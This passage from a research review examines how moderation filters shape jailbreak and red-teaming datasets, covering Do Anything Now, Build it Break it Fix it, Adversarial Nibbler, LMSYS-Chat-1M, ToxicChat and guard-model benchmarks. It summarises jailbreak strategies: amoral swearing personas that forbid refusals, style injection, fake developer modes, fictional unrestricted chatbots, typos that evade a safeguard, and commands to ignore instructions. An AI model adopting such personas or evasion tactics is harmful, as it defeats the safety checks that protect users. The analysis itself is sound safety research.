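The best evidence that offensive language can be part of the method comes from jailbreaks that people shared online. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected them from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. The first version of the study covered 666 jailbreak prompts, and the final version covered 1,405 from December 2022 to December 2023. No contest or common terms of use applied to these prompts, so they give some idea of what people write without a researcher's rules, though each platform had its own rules.

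To find families of related prompts, Shen and colleagues measured how many small edits it took to turn one prompt into another. They connected prompts that were similar enough and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into communities. The final version has 131 communities. The team studied 11 major ones closely, reading the prompts in each and giving each community a name.

In one community of jailbreak prompts, called "Toxic", the prompts explicitly require the model to use profanity in every sentence, according to Shen and colleagues. The most typical prompt has the model play an amoral chatbot that swears constantly, insults the user and never refuses a request. In the first version of the study, "Toxic" was the fourth-largest community, with 23 of the 666 prompts (about 3.5%). Its prompts appeared between March and April 2023 and spread mainly on Discord.

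The team tested prompts from the major communities by combining them with questions that OpenAI's policies barred its models from answering. The questions covered 13 topics, from malware and hate speech to legal and medical advice. An attempt succeeded if the model answered the question. The best prompt in the Toxic community succeeded 99.2% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 99.9% on GPT-4. Perspective API rated more than 22% of the answers to the community's prompts as toxic, compared with 0.01% for the "Basic" community, which consists of the original "do anything now" prompt and its close variants.

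The profanity often had nothing to do with the question. When someone asked how to treat unexplained joint pain, for example, the model swore at them and suggested painkillers or cutting off their arms. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) also reports that jailbreak prompts from the internet made ChatGPT respond in toxic language even to benign questions. The offensive language in these cases came from the character the prompt created.

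A contest with Tensor Trust's terms of use would have prohibited the typical Toxic prompt, because it explicitly asks for abuse. Removing the whole Toxic community would have cut only a few percent of the contest's prompts, but they would have included one of the most effective jailbreaks of the time.

### Did the swearing help?

Shen and colleagues did not test the Toxic prompts without the demand for profanity, so the prompts' success rates cannot show that the profanity mattered. The prompts also create a character without morals, forbid refusals and ban apologies and warnings, and any of these might have been enough. The "Advanced" community used other methods, such as pretending that ChatGPT had a developer mode. Its best prompt did better than the best Toxic one on three of the six models tested and worse on the other three, so swearing was not necessary for a very effective jailbreak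 in 2023.

The profanity could plausibly have helped, though. Schulhoff and colleagues list a technique called style injection, in which the attacker asks for a style that doesn't suit a refusal. They cite a request to avoid long words, which makes the model less likely to produce its usual professionally worded refusal. A demand to swear in every sentence could work in the same way, because a model that has begun an answer with a curse has already departed from the tone it normally uses to refuse. If this is right, the profanity is part of the method. A harmless style might work too, in which case a filter would remove only one form of the strategy.

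If every prompt in the community had demanded profanity and the model had obeyed, far more than 22% of the answers should have been toxic. The model may often have refused or stayed only partly in character, and Perspective may have given mild swearing a low score. The prompts may also be more varied than the community's name suggests. In the first version of the study, the ten words that best distinguished the community were mostly characters' names, along with "illegal" and "always", and included no swear words.

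Jailbreak prompts were on average only slightly more toxic than ordinary prompts from the same platforms, scoring 0.150 against 0.066 on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would let through a prompt that scored 0.150. The average jailbreak score rose during early 2023. Shen and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that attackers were finding more effective prompts, but it could also reflect the arrival of a few very profane jailbreak families, such as Toxic.

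### What a filter would do to jailbreak data

Shen and colleagues also measured how well OpenAI's moderation endpoint worked as a defence, by running it on GPT-3.5's answers and counting a flagged answer as a failed attack. Their results can be read as a simulation of a project that deletes every successful attack whose answer is flagged. Dividing the drop in the success rate by the original rate gives the share of successes that such a project would lose:

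| Topic of the question | Asked without a jailbreak | Average over jailbreaks | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 6% | 32% | 41% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 25% | 47% |
| Health advice | 0% | 19% | 86% |
| Pornography | 3% | 14% | 34% |
| Financial advice | 0% | 11% | 67% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 11% | 71% |
| Malware | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Fraud | 0% | 8% | 20% |

The average column shows that the filter would change the mix of topics, deleting about a third of the successful attacks on questions about physical harm but only a twelfth of those about malware. The version of the endpoint that Shen and colleagues used had no categories for illicit advice, so the current version would probably remove more of the answers about malware and fraud.

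The last column is more surprising, because the classifier flagged none of the health, legal or financial answers that GPT-3.5 gave when asked directly, but most of its answers to the same questions under the most effective jailbreak. Since the topics were the same, the jailbreak must have changed something else in the answers, most likely their language. The paper does not identify the jailbreak prompt. Its average success rate, 99.4%, equals that of the best "Advanced" prompt, so it may well have come from the Advanced community rather than the Toxic one.

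A project that deleted flagged answers would therefore have lost 43% of this prompt's successes, compared with 13% for jailbreaks on average. The strongest attack in the collection would have looked much weaker than it was. A project could have avoided this by keeping the attack and hiding only the model's answer, as long as it recorded the success first.

### After 2023

These success rates are for 2023 models, and most of the prompts stopped working before the end of that year. Shen and colleagues repeated the test on three versions of GPT-3.5. Prompts from the major communities succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. The November version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the question came with one of the prompts that no longer worked, so the team suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised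 the jailbreak prompts themselves.

The safeguard seems to have depended heavily on exact wording. When the team introduced typos into 5% of the words, the average success rate rose from 10.3% to 38.8%, and having a language model rephrase the prompts raised it almost as much. The strategies could therefore still work when the original prompts mostly failed. A note that a deleted prompt used an amoral character with a fixed style of speech may stay useful for longer than the prompt itself.

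Effective attacks in the later LLMail-Inject and Gray Swan competitions included forged system messages, fake reasoning and emails that looked like routine work. Neither lists profanity among its strategies. But making the assistant swear would not have helped send the confirmation email in LLMail-Inject, and it would have risked exposing the attack in Gray Swan's contest. Their results therefore can't settle whether a profane character still helps to jailbreak a chatbot. Testing that would require newer attacks aimed at getting harmful answers, from a collection that keeps attacks containing offensive language.

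## Build it Break it Fix it and Adversarial Nibbler: when only text that passes a filter counts

In Tensor Trust and HackAPrompt, an attack could succeed with or without offensive language. In Build it Break it Fix it, participants scored only if a classifier rated their text acceptable, and in Adversarial Nibbler, only if human raters did. Both projects show what people write when obvious wording doesn't score. Build it Break it Fix it also collected offensive messages without a filter, which provides a comparison group.

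### A game against the classifier

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) wanted a classifier that would recognise offensive messages even when people tried to fool it. The model under attack was therefore the moderation classifier itself.

The team first trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, about 10% of them offensive (the "build it" step). It then asked crowdworkers to write messages they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe ("break it"). A message counted as offensive if it would not be OK to send in a friendly conversation with someone the writer had just met online. The team then retrained the classifier on the successful messages ("fix it") and put the new version into the game. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one.

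Workers could earn up to five points per game and had two tries at each point. After every message, they saw whether the classifier had accepted it, so that they could learn its weaknesses. Points did not affect their pay, though the team gave bonuses for good effort.

Three rounds produced 1,000 successful messages each, which Dinan and colleagues call the adversarial collection. For the standard collection, they gave other tasks with the same instructions but no classifier to beat, and gathered another 3,000 offensive messages. The two collections differ greatly:

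| | Standard | Adversarial, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected messages containing profanity | 18.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Collected messages containing "not" | 2.8% | 5.8% | 5.5% | 9.8% |
| Workers' average score out of 5 | – | 4.56 | 2.56 | 1.6 |
| Share of all attempts that passed | – | 74.3% | 31.1% | 18.3% |
| Share of all attempts that the original classifier flagged | – | 25.7% | 24.3% | 16.9% |

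The profanity figures come from a search for words on a public list. Annotators also labelled 100 messages from the standard collection and 100 from the first adversarial round, without knowing which was which:

| | Standard | Adversarial, round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13% | 0% |
| Other offending words, such as "idiot" | 12% | 5% |
| Negation | 12% | 23% |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% |
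| Requires knowledge of the world | 8% | 14% |
| Sarcasm | 3% | 6% |
| Bullying | 60% | 28% |
| Aimed at a protected class | 16% | 25% |

With samples this small, the increases in figurative language and in attacks on protected classes could be due to chance, but the falls in profanity and bullying are too large to be. The filter therefore changed the kind of offence in the data as well as the wording. A project that blocks swearing could collect fewer crude insults but no less hostility towards minorities.

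### Did people change what they wrote?

Successful messages may lack profanity only because the classifier rejects most swearing, so this does not prove that workers swore less.

The rejected attempts help to separate these explanations. In tests, the original classifier caught about 60% of the offensive messages from the standard collection, but it flagged only 25.7% of workers' attempts in the first round of the game. Workers were apparently avoiding obvious wording before the classifier could reject it. The comparison is rough, because some attempts may have been too mild to count as offensive, and the team may have used a different threshold in the tests.

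Feedback on a single message seems to have mattered less. If every attempt in the first round had the same 74.3% chance of passing, two tries per point would give an average score of 5 × (1 − 0.257²), or 4.67. The actual average was 4.56. The same calculation gives 2.63 and 1.66 for the later rounds, again slightly above the actual scores. Second tries, which followed a rejection, were therefore no more successful than first ones. Weaker players needed more second tries, which may hide some learning, but knowing the aim of the game probably explains much of the players' success.

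Workers also took advantage of a change in format. In a fourth collection, Dinan and colleagues showed them part of a friendly conversation and asked for an offensive reply. The share of attempts that passed jumped to 76.8%, even though the classifier was the team's strongest so far. In one example, a speaker says they love to read, and the other replies that "reading the menu doesnt count". The classifier judged replies without the conversation, so it had little chance of recognising the insult.

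Something similar would probably happen in a red-teaming contest that blocks abusive wording. Participants who found abuse useful would look for another way to express it, and the organisers would see few flags.

### Training on text that passed the filter

Dinan and colleagues trained classifiers on each collection and tested them on both. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number and here runs from 0 to 100. All the classifiers also trained on the Wikipedia comments:

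| Added training data | F1 on Wikipedia comments | F1 on standard messages | F1 on adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original classifier) | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0 |
| Standard, all 3,000 | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Adversarial, all 3,000 | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The original classifier scores 0 on adversarial messages by design, because only messages that fooled it entered that collection. Training on adversarial messages instead of standard ones lowered the score on the standard test by 4.3 points and raised it on the adversarial test by 25.8. The F1 of the classifier trained on standard messages fell with each round of the game, from 68.6 on first-round messages to 13.7 on third-round ones.

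The experiment doesn't test whether a model trained only on filtered text, and so mostly on subtle abuse, would also recognise the crude kind. The Wikipedia training data contained roughly 11,700 offensive comments, compared with 2,400 offensive messages from the game, so every classifier was trained on plenty of ordinary abuse. The result supports adding filtered text to a collection that also has the unfiltered kind. It doesn't show that a developer could rely solely on data from a contest with the rude attacks removed.

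Training on adversarial messages also made the classifier flag more comments overall, including harmless ones. On the Wikipedia comments, its precision was 71%, against 82% for the classifier trained on standard messages, while its recall was 86% against 82%. Two years later, *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) still called it unclear which kind of data produces more robust models in the long term.

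### Adversarial Nibbler: prompts that look innocent

Adversarial Nibbler was a public challenge to find innocent-looking prompts that make image generators produce harmful pictures. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Parrish, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan for collecting two kinds of prompt. "Subversive" prompts disguise a harmful request to get it past a text filter. "Benign" prompts are ordinary requests that produce harmful images, as when a model asked for a Muslim man holding an object draws him with a gun. The challenge excluded openly harmful prompts.

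A participant typed a prompt and saw up to 12 images from several models, in random order and without the models' names. If one was harmful, the participant could submit it and answer four questions: what method the prompt used, how to reword it so that it described the harm openly, what kind of harm the image showed, and which group of people it targeted. The rewording records the explicit request behind an innocent-looking prompt.

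Five trained raters then judged each submission. Participants earned 0.2 points for each rater who considered the prompt safe and the image unsafe, with a bonus for variety. An openly harmful prompt would therefore earn little, even if it produced a shocking image. The organizers planned to update the leaderboard weekly so that participants could adjust their methods.

In a second paper, *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) report on the first round, which ran from July to October 2023. The 214 participants tried about 12,000 different prompts, and 88 of them submitted a total of 1,518 prompt-image pairs. The website saved every attempt, submitted or not, so a researcher could check whether people started with explicit requests and became subtler.

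About 48% of submissions did not meet the challenge's standard, because fewer than three of the five raters called the prompt safe. The organisers kept these submissions in the dataset with the raters' judgements attached, so the rule affected participants' scores without deleting their work. Anyone who prefers a different rule can apply it to the same data.

A classifier could not have reliably replaced the raters. Perspective API, at a threshold of 0.7, flagged 0.26% of the submitted prompts, or about four. A set of private classifiers flagged 23%, and an open-source classifier trained on Reddit posts flagged 54%, including many prompts that most raters considered safe. Perspective's low figure is understandable, since it is meant to detect rude comments and an image prompt usually describes a scene. But a project that relied on it would have treated nearly all its prompts as safe.

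### Intended and unintended gaps

Nibbler deliberately leaves out explicit prompts. An image service can often refuse an openly harmful request based on its text alone, and Parrish and colleagues wanted the cases where checking the text is not enough. Readers can tell from the dataset's stated scope what is missing. Tensor Trust's organisers wanted any attack that worked, so any abusive attacks missing from their data were left out unintentionally.

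The gap still matters when people reuse the data. A model could score well on Nibbler's prompts but fail to refuse an explicit request. Quaye and colleagues warn that the dataset is not enough for safety testing on its own.

Nibbler also has a gap that nobody planned. The harms in the first round were very unevenly distributed:

| Harm in the image (more than one possible) | Label chosen by the participant | Label chosen by at least three of five raters |
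|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 769 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 3 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 214 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 36 | 4 |
| Other | 94 | 38 |

Raters mostly agreed with participants about nudity but almost never about stereotypes. Quaye and colleagues suggest that judgements of stereotypes depend heavily on a person's background. If the organisers had kept only the harms that most raters confirmed, they would have lost nearly all of the stereotypes, the second-largest category. Human review restores good attacks that a classifier wrongly flags, but it can also remove a whole class of findings when reviewers judge harm differently from participants.

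The imbalance persisted. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) counted 6,105 prompts from four rounds, 3,748 of them distinct, with eight times as many in the sexual category as in the hate category. The team picked 250 prompts from each of four categories and had language models write variations. This evened out the numbers, but selecting or weighting prompts cannot recover those that nobody wrote. The language models also acted as another filter by refusing to vary some of the most sensitive prompts, which left the team with 27,650 new prompts instead of the planned 28,000.

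A later project suggests that the choice of participants contributed to the imbalance at least as much as the rule about innocent wording, though that rule may make hateful images harder to get. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, used Nibbler's interface with 524 participants at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India, and trained them to write prompts that looked harmless. Their 26,139 prompt-image pairs were spread more evenly across the harms than Nibbler's. Stereotypes and bias were the most common, sexual content was rare, and participants in Nigeria reported hate and harassment more often than those elsewhere. Supervisors also encouraged people to draw on local culture, so the two projects differed in more than their participants.

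One enthusiast also shaped the original data, trying about 7,161 prompts in the first round and submitting around 37% of all the pairs. Rastogi and colleagues found that a large part of Nibbler's prompts were unlike anything in their own collection, and most of these came from a single submitter. Quaye and colleagues limited the distortion by using only a random sample of the enthusiast's prompts in some analyses.

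### When people do not see the filter

Participants in both projects knew that their text had to pass a test. But many moderation filters work silently, and people may have no reason to adapt to a filter they haven't noticed.

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, each with 100,000 users, half of whom had offensive content hidden. The 2022 trial hid comments that another member had reported and that a classifier then scored as likely violations. Because reports often came late, views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. The second trial, begun in November 2023, scored posts and comments with Perspective API as soon as they appeared and hid those scoring at least 0.7 from the newsfeed. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

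Neither trial found a significant change in how often people visited, how much they read or posted, or how much offensive content they wrote. A weak intervention could explain the first trial's result, but the second filter was strong, which makes the overall finding more convincing.

The finding about offensive writing is less precise than the size of the trials suggests, because offensive comments were rare. Each group in the second trial wrote only about 100 of them in the two months after the trial began. By the study's own estimate, it could reliably detect a change of roughly half, so it might have missed a smaller one.

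The trials also assigned people to the two groups as readers, not as authors. An offensive post was hidden from some of its author's neighbours and shown to others, whichever group the author was in. The results therefore show how people behave when they see less offensive content, but give little evidence of how authors respond when a filter hides their own posts.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), an earlier study of Facebook, is closer to that question. It analysed 412 million comments, each of which Facebook had scored for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold. If a comment scored above a second, higher threshold, Facebook deleted it and warned the commenter. The study compared commenters whose comments scored just below each threshold with those whose comments scored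 just above it, since such comments should be nearly alike.

Hiding a comment had no significant effect on what its author did next, but deleting one with a warning did. Among people without a recent violation, deletion with a warning prevented about 0.12 further hidden or deleted comments per person in the following week, compared with an average of 0.23 for those just below the threshold. They also commented less at first, but that effect faded within weeks, while the drop in rule-breaking lasted. Grüning and Katsaros think the warning explains the difference, because people whose comments are hidden do not know it. This is plausible, but the deleted comments also had higher scores, and the study cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the deletion.

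Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured rule-breaking by the comments that Facebook later hid or deleted, so their result could mean that commenters became more civil or that they learned to phrase threats more subtly. Dinan and colleagues' workers show how quickly people can learn subtler phrasing when they want to.

People have much stronger reasons to adapt to a filter in an attack game than on a neighbourhood network. Nextdoor's members join under their real names, mostly write nothing offensive, and gain nothing by getting past a classifier. Players in a game make many attempts, compare the results and want to win. They soon notice even an unannounced filter if it blocks attacks or replaces the model's answers, because they see certain wording fail repeatedly.

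Tensor Trust scored text silently and reviewed it later, so players got no such signal. This should change their writing less than a filter that decides who wins. The terms of use could still have made players hold back. To measure that effect, organisers would have to vary the rules players see separately from the filter, which none of these studies did.

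## LMSYS-Chat-1M and ToxicChat: what a moderation classifier catches and misses

Some visitors to Chatbot Arena, a free website for chatting with language models and comparing their answers, tried jailbreaks without being asked to. Researchers have published two datasets from this site and a related demo. LMSYS-Chat-1M keeps the unsafe conversations and includes a moderation classifier's output for every message. ToxicChat adds human judgements, so researchers can measure how often the classifier was right.

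### A million conversations, including the unsafe ones

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is a public dataset of one million conversations that people had with 25 models between April and August 2023. The conversations came from about 210,000 IP addresses. Users could talk to one model or to two side by side without paying or registering, but they had to accept terms of use that let the researchers publish what they typed. Almost half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, an open model.

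Zheng and colleagues tried to remove conversations that contained personal information and otherwise left the text alone. They ran OpenAI's moderation endpoint on every user and model message and published the results next to the text. They kept the unsafe conversations so that researchers could use them to study safety. In the same paper, they trained a small moderation model on the top 1,000 flagged messages in each of five categories and built a set of jailbreaks to test other models, both of which required the flagged text.

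A conversation counts as flagged if the classifier flagged any message in it. This happened in 54,427 conversations, or 5.4%:

| Category | Flagged conversations | Share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 33,968 | 62% |
| Harassment | 21,167 | 39% |
| Violence | 9,499 | 17% |
| Hate | 3,591 | 7% |
| Self-harm | 863 | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a conversation can fall into several categories. A calm request for malware would normally have passed, because OpenAI had not yet added the illicit categories.

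Zheng and colleagues warn that the classifier probably missed many harmful conversations, since they found many unflagged ones when they read samples. They built a test of about 110 messages, most of them toxic, that the endpoint had not flagged. The version OpenAI released in August 2023 scored an F1 of 0.36 on this test, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4. Because the test consists of the old version's misses, this score is a poor guide to how well the endpoint handled ordinary toxic text, but it suggests that the update fixed only some of those misses.

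### Counting jailbreaks with the same classifier

Zheng and colleagues also used the flags to count jailbreaks. An "attempt" is a conversation in which the classifier flagged a user message, and a "success" is one in which it flagged an answer. The last column divides successes by attempts:

| Model | Conversations | Attempts | Successes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 | 6,721 | 95% |
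| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 | 13,463 | 85% |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 | 2,112 | 69% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7,578 | 175 | 94 | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 | 109 | 30% |
| Claude 2 | 2,241 | 78 | 18 | 23% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 | 53 | 6% |

The order is plausible, with open models that had no safety training at the top. But the measure is circular, because the same classifier is used to identify both attacks and successful attacks. If someone politely asks a model to play an unscrupulous chemist and gets dangerous instructions in a calm, professional tone, the classifier may flag neither message, and this successful jailbreak would then appear in neither column. The ratio is therefore at best a success rate for jailbreaks written in language that the classifier detects, not for jailbreaks in general.

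The definitions also include conversations that aren't jailbreaks. If somebody asks Vicuna for an erotic story and gets one, the conversation counts as both an attempt and a success, although no trick was necessary. Sexual content appears in 81% of Vicuna-13B's successes and 93% of Vicuna-33B's. A refusal that discusses the harmful request can also set off the classifier, and would then count as a success. Since the definition of a success doesn't mention the user's message, a polite attack with a flagged answer could count as a success without counting as an attempt.

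Attempts were also more common with some models than others, making up 23% of Vicuna-33B's conversations but only 3% of Vicuna-13B's. The two models are closely related, so the difference probably comes from who was using them. Zheng and colleagues noticed groups of very similar messages that scripts may have submitted in bulk, and a single script could produce thousands of attempts.

The team's jailbreak test has the same circularity. The team took the top five attempts for each of ten models and counted a new answer as jailbroken if the endpoint flagged it. Jailbreak rates ranged from 16% for Llama-2-13B-chat to 74% for Alpaca-13B, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 both at 34%. On this measure, a model that gives harmful instructions politely looks safer than one that swears while giving the same instructions. The distortion could be large, because the share of flagged answers varied widely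 between jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' tests.

### ToxicChat: checking the classifier against people

To find out what a classifier misses, somebody has to read the messages it did not flag. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this in *ToxicChat* for a random sample of the opening messages people sent to the Vicuna demo between 30 March and 12 April 2023. They dropped very short and non-English prompts and masked personal details. In a trial, four of the researchers labelled the same 720 prompts. They agreed on 96% of them, and 7.2% were toxic.

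During the trial, the team noticed prompts that tried to trick the chatbot into a toxic answer with seemingly harmless text, and labeled them separately as "jailbreaking". One asks the model to be "Peebo", a chatbot that can answer anything because it is fictional and has no ethical restrictions. Other toxic prompts were also polite, such as a request to rank races by IQ that ended with "Thanks!".

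Reading every prompt would have taken too long, so the team used Perspective API to rule some out. It counted any prompt that scored below about 0.037 as non-toxic without reading it. In the first stage, this ruled out 4,668 of 7,599 prompts. The team read the remaining 2,931 and, in a second stage, another 2,756. Two people read each of these prompts, the team discussed every disagreement, and it used GPT-4 to look for toxic prompts that the readers had missed. In their summary of the project, Lin and colleagues report that the dataset had 10,166 prompts after some final deletions, 5,634 of them labelled by people. About 7.1% of all prompts are toxic and 1.75% are jailbreaks.

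Ruling prompts out by score is itself a moderation filter, with the weakness that ToxicChat was meant to measure. In the trial, it would have missed only 1 of 48 toxic prompts, but with a sample that small, the true miss rate could be as high as about 11%. Perspective also tends to give polite jailbreaks low scores. The unread prompts therefore probably include a few toxic ones, and the true rates may be slightly higher than the published ones.

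Lin and colleagues split the prompts randomly into a training half and a test half, and measured existing classifiers on the test half. They also trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on the training half for comparison:

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Share of jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 84.3% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.7 | 90.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
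| ToxDectRoberta, trained on tweets | 75.9% | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT, trained on posts from banned Reddit communities | 6.3% | 77.3% | 60.5% |
| RoBERTa, trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% |

These figures cover only the human-labelled part of the test half, and the jailbreak column covers even fewer prompts. The percentages for the four existing classifiers are consistent with a total of 86 jailbreaks, of which OpenAI's endpoint would have caught nine and Perspective one. With so few jailbreaks, the endpoint's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 19%.

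The practical effect is easier to see with 10,000 prompts. At ToxicChat's overall rates and the endpoint's measured precision and recall, the result would be roughly this:

| | Prompts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, including jailbreaks | 710 | 83 | 627 |
| Jailbreaks alone | 175 | 18 | 157 |
| Harmless | 9,290 | 15 | 9,275 |

Deleting the 98 flagged prompts would leave about nine-tenths of the jailbreaks in a project's data, but it would also leave most of the toxic text, so the filter would be nearly useless for cleaning the data. Perspective would flag only about 21 of the 10,000 prompts, two of them harmless. HateBERT catches far more, but it wrongly flags about 15 prompts for every one it flags correctly.

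Lin and colleagues attribute the misses to training data. Most toxicity classifiers were trained on social media posts, where people state their views directly, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. RoBERTa caught 5.1% of the jailbreaks when trained on a mixture of six older toxicity datasets and 83.5% when trained on ToxicChat. Giving the classifier the chatbot's answer as well as the prompt made almost no difference, and a version given only the answer caught 54.4%.

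### Newer classifiers on the same prompts

ToxicChat has since become a standard test, usually scored with F1. The 2023 F1 scores were 20.6% for OpenAI's endpoint and 5.3% for Perspective. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 25.4% for OpenAI, 28.5% for Perspective and 57.6% for Microsoft's Azure service. Perspective's higher score may well come from a lower threshold rather than a better classifier. *ExpGuard* cites Markov and colleagues' description of OpenAI's first-generation system, so the 25.4% may not apply to the current model.

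The current model, omni-moderation, also had low recall in other tests. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), it blocked 46% of harmful medical questions and wrongly flagged almost no harmless ones. Two small open classifiers blocked more than 98% of the harmful questions, but one, Llama Guard 3 1B, also blocked 6.4% of the harmless clinical questions. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of fan communities for romance games aimed at women, found that omni-moderation caught 12% of toxic posts on the Chinese network Weibo and 6% on Reddit.

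Guard models are language models that developers train or instruct to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, and they do much better on ToxicChat. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives F1 scores of 79.3% and 79.9% for two open models that reason from a written policy, and 81.0% for GPT-5 in its thinking mode. *RealGuard* (2026) compares 16 existing guard models and settings with its own on 2,853 test prompts, and the best reached 83.0%.

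These scores depend heavily on the set-up. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, ran 15 guard models on ToxicChat in September 2026, and none scored above 61%. Six of them also appear in *RealGuard*:

| Guard model | F1 in *RealGuard* | F1 in the September 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 82.7% (loose), 68.5% (strict) | 58% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 83.0% (loose), 69.2% (strict) | 58% |
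| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 77.7% (loose), 64.8% (strict) | 55% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 76.9% | 55% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 54.0% | 30% |
| Llama Guard 4-12B | 51.2% | 26% |

The larger Qwen3Guard models ranked at or near the top in both tests and Llama Guard ranked at the bottom, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores. The model behind *OpenGuardrails* (2025) scored 79.1% in its developers' report and 56% in the rerun. Oblakov and colleagues used each model's published prompt format, but caution that an unexpectedly low score may be due to their adapter or the benchmark as well as the model.

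Part of the difficulty comes from ToxicChat's labels. *CourtGuard* (2026) audited cases where a guard model's verdict disagreed with the label, and found many borderline sexual and harassing prompts, on which policies differ. It also found that combining the separate toxicity and jailbreak labels into one verdict causes disagreements, especially when the chatbot refused the jailbreak. The treatment of borderline text can change scores considerably. Qwen3Guard's strict setting flags more prompts than its other setting, and scores about 14 points lower on ToxicChat for the 4B and 8B models.

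Classifiers have improved more at catching jailbreaks. *RealGuard* reports that the best guards reached an F1 of 95.3% on 89 adversarial ToxicChat prompts. If all 89 count as harmful, those guards caught 81 of them, whereas OpenAI's classifier caught nine of 86 in 2023. RealGuard's own models were trained on ToxicChat's training half, so they may do worse on unfamiliar attacks. Still, a project that automatically deleted flagged text could now lose nine-tenths of its jailbreaks instead of one-tenth.

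Newer guards may also flag a prompt for the attack's method rather than its content. Choi and colleagues found that some guards, including Llama Guard 3, flagged harmful prompts on specialist topics more often after a jailbreak technique had disguised them. They suspect that the guards missed the harm in the original prompts but detected the structure of the attack. In Oblakov and colleagues' comparison, the guards flagged between 66% and 90% of 4,417 English prompt injections. The 2023 endpoint would have passed a Tensor Trust attack that contained no offensive language, but a guard that looks for injections might flag it, even though the attack aimed to elicit only two harmless words.

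The older services still often miss polite, technical requests. Choi and colleagues wrote harmful prompts in the language of finance, medicine and law, such as a request for ways to hide "haircuts", the discounts lenders apply to risky assets. OpenAI's endpoint scored an F1 of 0.5% on these prompts, compared with 84.4% for the guard model WildGuard.

### Word patterns against moderation flags

A second detector can reveal some of what the moderation endpoint misses in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched the dataset's 1.5 million English user messages for eight kinds of word pattern, including profanity, insults, threats, and commands to ignore earlier instructions. The patterns matched 31,755 messages. The endpoint's harassment and hate categories had flagged 16,484, and only 3,240 messages were in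 both groups.

The two detectors agree on 97% of messages, but mainly because most messages trigger neither. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is only 0.12, where 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 means they agree completely. About 350 messages would be expected to trigger both detectors by chance, so the actual overlap is larger than chance would produce, but still small.

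Counting flags in every moderation category improves the result only somewhat, with 38.6% of the messages that matched a pattern flagged. Commands to ignore instructions mostly passed unflagged because they contain nothing toxic. A project that removes flagged text would therefore keep most plain versions of this attack strategy, one of the best known.

The moderation flags mostly caught requests for toxic text rather than abuse of the model. Zeng and colleagues examined 223 messages that the endpoint had flagged for harassment or hate but matched no pattern. Only 8.1% were aimed at the assistant. Many used a template that asked the model to say something toxic as a member of some group, and others asked for racist stories or jokes. These requests would be attacks in a red-teaming project with harmful targets.

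The pattern detector made many mistakes of its own. Zeng and colleagues had a language model judge a sample of matches. A match counted as correct only if the user was addressing the assistant in their own voice:

| Pattern | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak commands | 82.4% |
| Sexual coercion | 73.1% |
| Threats | 49.3% |
| Deceptive manipulation, such as false authority | 39.1% |
| Insults | 30.0% |
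| Aggressive demands | 16.5% |
| Profanity | 11.5% |
| Identity hate | 1.3% |

Many of the matches that the endpoint didn't flag were harmless, so the low kappa doesn't measure only its misses. The finding about jailbreak commands is more reliable because that category had the highest precision. One of the researchers checked some of the judge's decisions by hand and mostly agreed with them, but the check included only one pattern category, profanity.

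A researcher read 29 messages that neither detector had marked and found four that should have been. Three of the four were templates that solicited content or applied pressure through role-play. The 29 were not a random sample, so they can't give a reliable miss rate.

### Jailbreaks at the start, insults later

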